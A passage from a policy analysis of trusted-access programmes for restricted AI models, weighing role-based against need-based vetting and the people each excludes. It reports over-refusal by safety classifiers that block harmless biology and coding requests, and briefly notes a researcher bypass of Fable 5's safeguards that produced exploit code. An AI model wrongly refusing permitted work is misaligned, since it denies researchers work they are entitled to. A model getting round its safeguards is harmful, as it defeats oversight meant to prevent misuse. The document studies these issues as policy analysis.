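A need rule might also attract more dishonest applicants, since people without professional standing could apply. If 250 dishonest people applied instead of 100, a 2% error rate would admit five, as many as under the role rule. A developer could avoid this by requiring applicants to pass both a role check and the need test.

Some cases of misuse are also more harmful than others. One dishonest applicant with a plan might do more damage than a dozen thieves who want free use of a good model. In biology, where a single answer might be enough to cause serious harm, the dishonest applicant and the patient insider are probably the main worry, so a large reduction in theft would help less there than in cyber.

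### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at an Army research institute, had acted alone in sending the letters. He died in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

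If the US Department of Justice was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the attacker had both a role and a need. Ivins had worked on anthrax at the US Army's infectious disease research institute since 1980 and had published more than 50 papers on it. Investigators traced the spores to a flask he kept for vaccine studies. The department said in a 2008 statement that nobody had received material from the flask without going through him. A reviewer could have checked his credentials and his project and found both genuine.

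His use of the laboratory might have given more warning. According to the US Department of Justice, he spent more than 31 hours there outside normal working hours in September 2001, compared with less than nine in total from January to July. No major experiment explained the change, and he couldn't explain it to investigators. They also found 14 withdrawals from the flask missing from its log, though some were transfers to other researchers.

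A supervisor who compared those hours with Ivins's approved work would have had reason to ask about them. But scientists work late for many reasons, and Ivins might have given a plausible answer. The log was a weak control because he kept it himself. An AI developer has an advantage because it can record users' requests itself.

The scientific evidence against Ivins is weaker than the department claimed. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed it at the FBI's request. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The link to the flask was "not as conclusive as stated" by the department. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it, and some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently. The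 review did not assess the rest of the criminal investigation or anyone's guilt.

If the department's account is right, the case shows what an insider with both a role and a need could do, but not how common such insiders are or whether people with a need are more dangerous than people with only a role.

### Unauthorised access in 2026

The best-documented incident of 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor.

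The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and said it had no indication that the activity had spread further.

On this account, the incident was diversion, since someone with some legitimate access shared it with people who had none. Neither a role test nor a need test for customers would have stopped the group, because its members never applied. A developer could reduce this risk by following the principle of least privilege and giving each contractor access only to the systems his job requires.

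In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Parameter relayed a report by the news site Semafor that the order stemmed partly from intelligence that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This is a second-hand account of a suspicion, so it shouldn't count as a confirmed case.

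The shutdown shows a practical weakness in account approval. According to Parameter, Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality during individual API sessions. A developer that has verified an organisation may still not know who is using its account.

The evidence of a trade in ordinary access is firmer. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reported in August that researchers at the security company Okta had found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. One service, with about 880 users, sold access to generally available models such as Opus 4.8, not to a restricted tier.

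A similar market operates in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants were selling access to it, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that resellers have also created shell companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. Anthropic alleged in a June letter to two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks, according to TweakTown.

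If people will set up companies to get ordinary models, some will presumably do the same for restricted ones. TechInformed reports that Anthropic named security research programmes among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and tightened its checks on them. This fraud is a reason to reject weak evidence of role, such as a recent business registration, but it doesn't favour access by need, because whoever runs a shell company can also invent a project for it.

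### Controls that depend on neither rule

A developer can protect accounts the same way whether it grants access by role or by need. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, shortens login sessions and alerts users to new logins. It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, because a thief who controls someone's phone number could use it to get in. But OpenAI's support staff can't help a user who loses every means of recovery.

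OpenAI required this setting from June 1 for individuals using its most permissive cyber models. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. From September 1, individuals also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those without one would keep ChatGPT but return to standard model access.

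A hardware-backed passkey keeps a secret on a physical device and uses it to answer a new challenge at each login. If a tester opens a fake login page, he has no password to type into it, and an answer his device produced for the fake site would not work on the real one. Biometric Update distinguishes the passkey from the identity check, which links a real person to the account. The passkey doesn't stop the owner from misusing the account, and it may not stop a thief who controls the owner's computer while the owner is logged in.

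Software needs different protection because it often connects with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. A thief who copies the key can use it from another machine until it expires, which takes at most a week under Anthropic's seven-day limit. As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic planned to stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on December 15 and to require phishing-resistant logins. It advised customers to switch to a system in which software proves its identity without a long-lived key. The two higher tiers already required customers to turn off API keys in Anthropic's Console, where customers manage their API access.

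Caps on users reduce the number of accounts that a thief could take over. In the Console, every administrator counts towards the higher tiers' limits of 75 and 25 users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users is back within the limit. Administrators therefore have a good reason to remove people who don't use the access.

Such caps could give a role rule much of the need rule's advantage against theft. In the invented example, if employers gave access to only one in ten of the 10,000 people, exposure would fall from 120,000 account-months to 12,000, and nobody would have to review a project. A developer could also suspend any account left idle for a month and require a new identity check to reopen it. This would inconvenience a defender who keeps access for emergencies, but much less than a new application would.

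Organisations in Anthropic's two higher tiers must attest to background checks, which are aimed at dishonest applicants and insiders. A check can reveal a past conviction but can't predict what someone will do after ten more years in the job. For Specialized Access, organisations must also attest to single sign-on, which lets staff log in through one central system, and to managed devices with malware protection. These measures help against theft but do little to prevent deliberate misuse by an employee.

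Data retention helps the developer detect and investigate misuse. By default, Anthropic keeps data from everyone in its cyber programme, and it requires that people can review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, didn't yet support such reviews in December, so most of its customers couldn't join the programme through it. If an employee of an organisation exempt from retention misused the programme, Anthropic would have less evidence to examine.

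Diversion is harder to control with technology, so Anthropic also considers an organisation's circumstances. In October 2026, Anthropic said it might refuse access because of the risk that capabilities could be diverted or that someone could compel the organisation to provide access. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An applicant with excellent credentials and a genuine project could still be a poor choice on these grounds.

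### Misuse data by tier

Developers could replace the invented numbers with real ones by publishing, for each tier, the number of account-months and the number of confirmed misuse cases by each of the four routes. Without the account-months, a tier with 5,000 users would look more dangerous than one with 50 simply because it was bigger.

Data on whether the owners of stolen accounts were using them at the time would be especially useful. If most of the accounts had been idle for weeks, closing access between projects would prevent many thefts. If most were in active use, a need rule would prevent few, and developers would do better to spend the money on login and device security.

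When dishonest applicants or insiders misuse their access, developers could report how often the misuse was consistent with the approved purpose. If it usually was, knowing that purpose would not have helped a monitor notice the misuse. If it usually wasn't, requiring a documented project would be worthwhile even though some applicants lie about theirs.

A need rule might raise the number of confirmed cases of misuse while reducing actual misuse, because a reviewer with a project description can recognise some misuse that would otherwise look like normal work. Developers could partly correct for this by having the same investigators examine a random sample of accounts under each rule, including accounts nobody had flagged.

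A single developer might also have too few thefts to learn from. In the invented example, the need rule's 3,000 account-months would produce no thefts in about three years out of four, even if each open account were as easy to steal as under the role rule. A year without a theft would be very weak evidence that the project accounts were safer. Several developers would have to pool their figures over several years, or count more common events, such as blocked logins and accounts that users had lent to colleagues.

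## Who is shut out, and what delay costs

A check strict enough to stop impostors will also exclude some honest people. Role tests and need tests exclude different people, although large, well-known institutions do better under both. Other applicants fail because of the country they work in or the customers they serve, and some who pass get access too late to use it.

### People without the right record

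A role test works badly for skilled people who lack a record that the developer accepts. As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic let individuals apply only for Defense Access. A researcher who had reported a hundred serious flaws therefore couldn't apply on his own for the tier that covered exploit development, though a testing firm with one recent CVE credit could.

New firms have a similar problem. Suppose two experienced testers leave a large company to start their own. Anthropic wants a testing firm's CVE credit or accreditation to be in the firm's own name, so the founders can't use the credits their old employer earned. The route for smaller firms requires a business registration at least a year old. The founders' quickest way to get access might be to find a new flaw and report it under the new firm's name. That is a fair test of skill, but they would have to do it with less help from Claude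 than their established competitors have.

In biology, Carter and Butchello found that fair access was a central concern among the people they interviewed for NTI. They write that measures of legitimacy often favour users at established, well-resourced institutions over those at newer, poorer or nontraditional ones, particularly in the Global South. The disadvantage can also grow, because a scientist who is refused access for having published little loses a tool that might have helped her publish more.

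This finding rests on experts' judgement, and Carter and Butchello don't count the scientists who have been refused access. But one of their case studies shows how newcomers can lose out without anyone intending it. A small foundation shares biological datasets under access rules that mainly protect its contributors' chance to publish first. It hasn't seen a need for formal checks on users because it has worked mostly with people it already knows. A scientist whom nobody there has met would have no such relationship to rely on.

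Some people may never apply. One interviewee said that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests will make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Carter and Butchello also warn that some international users might find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government.

Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria that take account of applicants from less established institutions. One wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge the evidence, and another stressed free or low-cost access for all legitimate users.

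Flexibility makes it harder for platforms to apply their criteria consistently. A reviewer allowed to accept an unusual explanation from a laboratory in Malawi might also accept a weak one from a famous university. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the alternative kinds of proof it accepts, such as a letter from a health ministry, and having reviewers record why they accepted one.

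### People without a project to show

A need test gives the little-known laboratory a better chance if it has a definite project, but it works against people who are still exploring. The researcher who bought a router to look for unknown flaws can't name one yet. A biologist may want a restricted tool to get the early results that would win her a grant, so she has no grant to show when she applies. NTI's framework would also accept evidence of institutional support or a colleague's confirmation, but those help only if her institution already backs the idea.

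A need test also favours people who are good at writing applications. A large university employs staff who help with applications, while a small hospital may have one person running all its computers. Even the 45 minutes that NIH estimates for a first data request would be a long time for someone whose network is under attack.

| Applicant | Role test | Need test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher looking for unknown flaws | Often fails, with no organisation behind him | Often fails, with no defined task |
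| New testing firm with a signed client | Fails until it has a record | Passes |
| Scientist at a little-known institute with a funded project | Doubtful | Passes |
| Established laboratory between projects | Passes | Fails |
| Hospital administrator during an attack | Fails | Passes, if someone reads the application in time |

A developer that requires both tests excludes everyone who fails either. One that accepts either test excludes far fewer, but it also gives impostors two ways in. Suppose each test wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants, and, as in the earlier invented example, 5% of dishonest applicants pass the role test and 2% pass the need test. If the results of the two tests are independent, the developer gets these error rates:

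| Rule | Honest applicants refused | Dishonest applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | 19% | 0.1% |
| Pass either test | 1% | 6.9% |

In practice the results of the two tests won't be independent. An unknown researcher with exploratory work tends to fail both, so accepting a pass on either would still shut out more than 1% of honest applicants. A developer could reasonably accept either for malware analysis and require both for designing viral proteins, where one dishonest user could do much more damage.

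### Country and customers

In October 2026, Anthropic listed five considerations that might keep an organisation out of its Cyber Verification Program:

- **The nature of the work.** The programme is for defence, and an organisation whose main business is something else may not qualify.
- **Verification.** Anthropic must be able to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
- **The operating environment.** Anthropic considers local law and regulation, the risk of diversion, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to give access.
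- **The end customers.** Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
- **The tier.** Requirements rise with the level of access.

An organisation's main business is part of its role, and verification covers identity as well as role. But neither role nor need explains a refusal based on the operating environment. For example, an accredited testing firm might have a signed contract from a local hospital but operate in a country whose security services can order companies to hand over their tools. Anthropic might refuse the firm because of its government's powers, even though its role is suitable and its need is documented.

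The concern is legitimate, because a firm can't promise to resist an order that its country's law makes binding. But a firm can hardly change its country's surveillance law, whereas a tester without a certificate can take an exam. The concern about end customers is similar, though a firm could in principle give up its police contracts. Anthropic didn't name any countries or explain how much military or police work was too much, so a firm in either position can't tell in advance whether applying is worth the trouble.

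By December 2, Anthropic had removed this list from its help page. It may still consider these things, but a refused applicant now has less information to work with.

### The US restrictions of June 2026

The US order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 excluded people by nationality. The government issued it three days after the models' release. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

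Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others with the report could repeat the comparison.

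On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, but Anthropic was still working with it that day to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

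The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American and had government approval. A rule based on nationality excludes defenders such as Poland's computer emergency team. A government worried about foreign armies and spies may still prefer such a rule, since a hostile state can give its agents both credentials and a cover project, but the rule would exclude many more allies than enemies.

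*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Carter and Butchello recommend hosting partly because it widens access, but hosting also makes such a shutdown possible.

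In a milder case, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't quite the process the company thought best.

The government also helps review every new applicant in depth for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest cyber tier. In October Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations in the US and abroad eligible. This suggests that eligibility depends partly on the government's agreement, but Anthropic's help page doesn't give the government's criteria. During the June dispute, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. A power company outside the US that was refused Specialized Access could reasonably ask for the same kind of process.

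Ending the restrictions also had a downside for ordinary programmers. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more.

### How long applicants wait

In October 2026, Anthropic aimed to answer all applications to its cyber programme within seven business days. By December 2 it had set separate targets.

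| Application | Target |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, but reviews were taking longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | None |
| Managed service or constrained product for customers | About one week |

These are targets, and Anthropic doesn't say how long applicants actually wait. After approval, customers who use Claude through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days to get Mythos.

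The hospital administrator has one week to test her server. If the hospital applies for Defense Access on the first day and Anthropic meets its target, she has five days left to confirm that the flaw is real. If she also needs an exploit, a decision on Red Team Access would come at least a week too late, even if the hospital qualified. She would do better to hire a testing firm that already has approval to serve customers, if the hospital can pay for one. Delay therefore does the most harm to organisations that can't afford to hire such a firm.

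Testing firms lose time too. A firm that applies for Red Team Access and then for approval of a managed service would wait about three weeks if Anthropic met both targets. It may lose a client who needs a test sooner, while a competitor approved in October can start at once. This disadvantage is greatest in the first months of a programme and shrinks as more firms are approved.

Planned biological research can usually tolerate a two-week wait, but biologists have waited much longer for Anthropic's strongest models. On August 27, eleven weeks after launching Fable 5, Anthropic said that biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus-class models. It had just enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme for life scientists, which it was setting up with the US government.

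Anthropic defends its original block on biology by comparing it with holding the whole model back for weeks or months until the biology safeguards were better. That is a good defence of releasing Fable 5 to everyone else, but it is less helpful to a vaccine researcher, who could not have used the model in her own field under either plan.

### How much legitimate work the safeguards block

Anthropic reported in August that its new classifier cut biology fallbacks, the requests sent to a weaker model, by 85%. It did not give the fallback rate from before or after the change, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the remaining fallbacks affect one biology request in ten or one in a thousand.

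The figure also covers all biology fallbacks, both mistaken and intended. But Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use content. If it did, most of the requests that dropped out of the count were harmless, so the original classifier's fallbacks were mistaken far more often than not.

Anthropic blocks dual-use work on purpose, so it doesn't count a virologist's blocked request as a mistake. A developer could therefore bring its false-positive rate close to zero and still block most of the work done by the people trusted access is meant for.

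Wybitul tried to estimate the burden across all users. He concluded that even a badly designed system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He used Anthropic's published dataset of a million anonymised conversations on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, grouped by topic. He added up the topics whose names contained terms such as "virus", "bacteria", "genom" or "infect", and left out those with terms such as "nutri" or "agric". For comparison, he noted that Constitutional Classifiers, an existing safeguard system, wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

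He calls 0.85% an upper bound because a better system would ask for verification less often, but the true figure could be higher. His search terms leave out "toxin" and "vaccine", though they also include "neuro", which brings in a lot of harmless brain science. The data also exclude companies that use Claude through its API, where much professional research may take place. The estimate covers only biology, so it doesn't measure the burden on cyber defenders.

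The larger problem is that an average over all users doesn't measure the burden on the few who would be interrupted most. Using a similar method, Wybitul found that biology of any kind made up 2.98% of conversations. By his figures, the imagined system would interrupt more than a quarter of conversations about biology, and perhaps nearly all of a virologist's. An interruption is still much milder than a refusal, since a user would need only one basic identity check, which he estimates would cost under $2. But his highest-risk category requires a biosafety certification, and a scientist who can't get one would be refused every time.

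The developers admit the burden exists. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. In June Anthropic mentioned users' complaints that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, but it did so to show the government how strong the safeguards were. Neither statement shows how many people had trouble or how badly it affected them.

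For defenders, the best measurement is still the refusal rate from the student competition, which doesn't measure lost work. A student who rewords a prompt and gets an answer loses a minute, while a defender who gives up may leave a flaw open for months. Measuring lost work would require asking blocked users whether they reworded the request, used another company's model, did the work by hand or dropped it.

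### Lower tiers, appeals and sponsors

Anthropic already grants applicants a lower cyber tier while it reviews them for a higher one, which makes the delay less harmful. A testing firm can analyse malware while it waits for permission to write exploits. This adds little risk, because the firm has already met the lower tier's requirements. But the practice doesn't help people whose identity Anthropic can't confirm, or those whose work falls entirely in the higher tier.

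Refused applicants can reapply after a week, but as of December 2 Anthropic's help page described no appeal. Reapplying is enough for someone who sent the wrong certificate, but it is nearly useless for a firm refused because of its country's laws, which won't have changed a week later. Such a firm needs to know the reason for the refusal and have someone else review the decision.

Developers may be reluctant to give reasons for a refusal, because an impostor can use them to improve his next attempt and some may rest on secret intelligence. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the applicant which general ground it failed on without giving the threshold or the source. A firm refused because of its customers can then offer not to use the account for police work, and one refused because of its country can stop applying. An appeal would also have to be quick to be worth much, since the administrator's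 week would be over before most committees could meet.

A sponsor can help someone who has no record of her own, but risks being blamed for what a stranger does and may gain little. Funders have a better reason to take that risk, because they want the research they pay for to succeed. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could rely on membership or sponsorship within a community that shares a funder or a purpose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations has already committed to an equitable platform for its own biological AI tools. For scientists without the right certificate, Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve people manually.

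Another remedy is to accept people who lack the required status if they have a good project. Anthropic does this when it gives away ordinary access. In August, its free plan for laboratories was open only to principal investigators at academic or nonprofit institutions, who could then add their teams, but any researcher could apply to its AI for Science programme for up to $50,000 in credits per project. A cyber programme could offer a similar second route, giving the administrator short-term access for one device after the hospital's director confirmed the test.

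None of these remedies would have helped a foreign defender in June 2026, because neither an appeal to Anthropic nor a sponsor could overturn a government order based on nationality.

### Counting the people who are turned away

Developers could publish refusal figures by region, size and age of organisation, and main ground for refusal, in groups large enough to hide individual applicants. Clearer forms would solve much of the problem if most refused applicants had sent the wrong documents, but changing from a role test to a need test would do little for applicants refused because of their country or clients.

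A higher refusal rate in one region wouldn't prove bias, because the applications might differ. A developer could test for bias by having a second team review a sample of applications with the names of institutions and countries hidden. If the second team approved many more applicants from little-known institutions than the first did, the first team probably gave too much weight to reputation. The test could mislead, because the country is sometimes a proper reason for refusal and a project description may reveal where the applicant works.

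A developer could compare the two rules directly by taking a sample of applications and giving one team the evidence of each applicant's role and another team the evidence of need. This would show how many applicants each rule excludes and how many fail both. The developer would then have to investigate some of the applicants that only one team admitted, to find out whether the other team had rejected an honest person or an impostor.

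Refusal data leave out people who never finish an application. A developer can count abandoned forms and see which question people stopped at. If many stop at the request for a photo ID, the problem is probably privacy or missing documents, but if they stop at the project description, it is more likely that they lack time or that their work is too exploratory to describe easily. Only a survey can reach people who never opened the form, and it would have to be anonymous because they include the scientists who are afraid to give their names.
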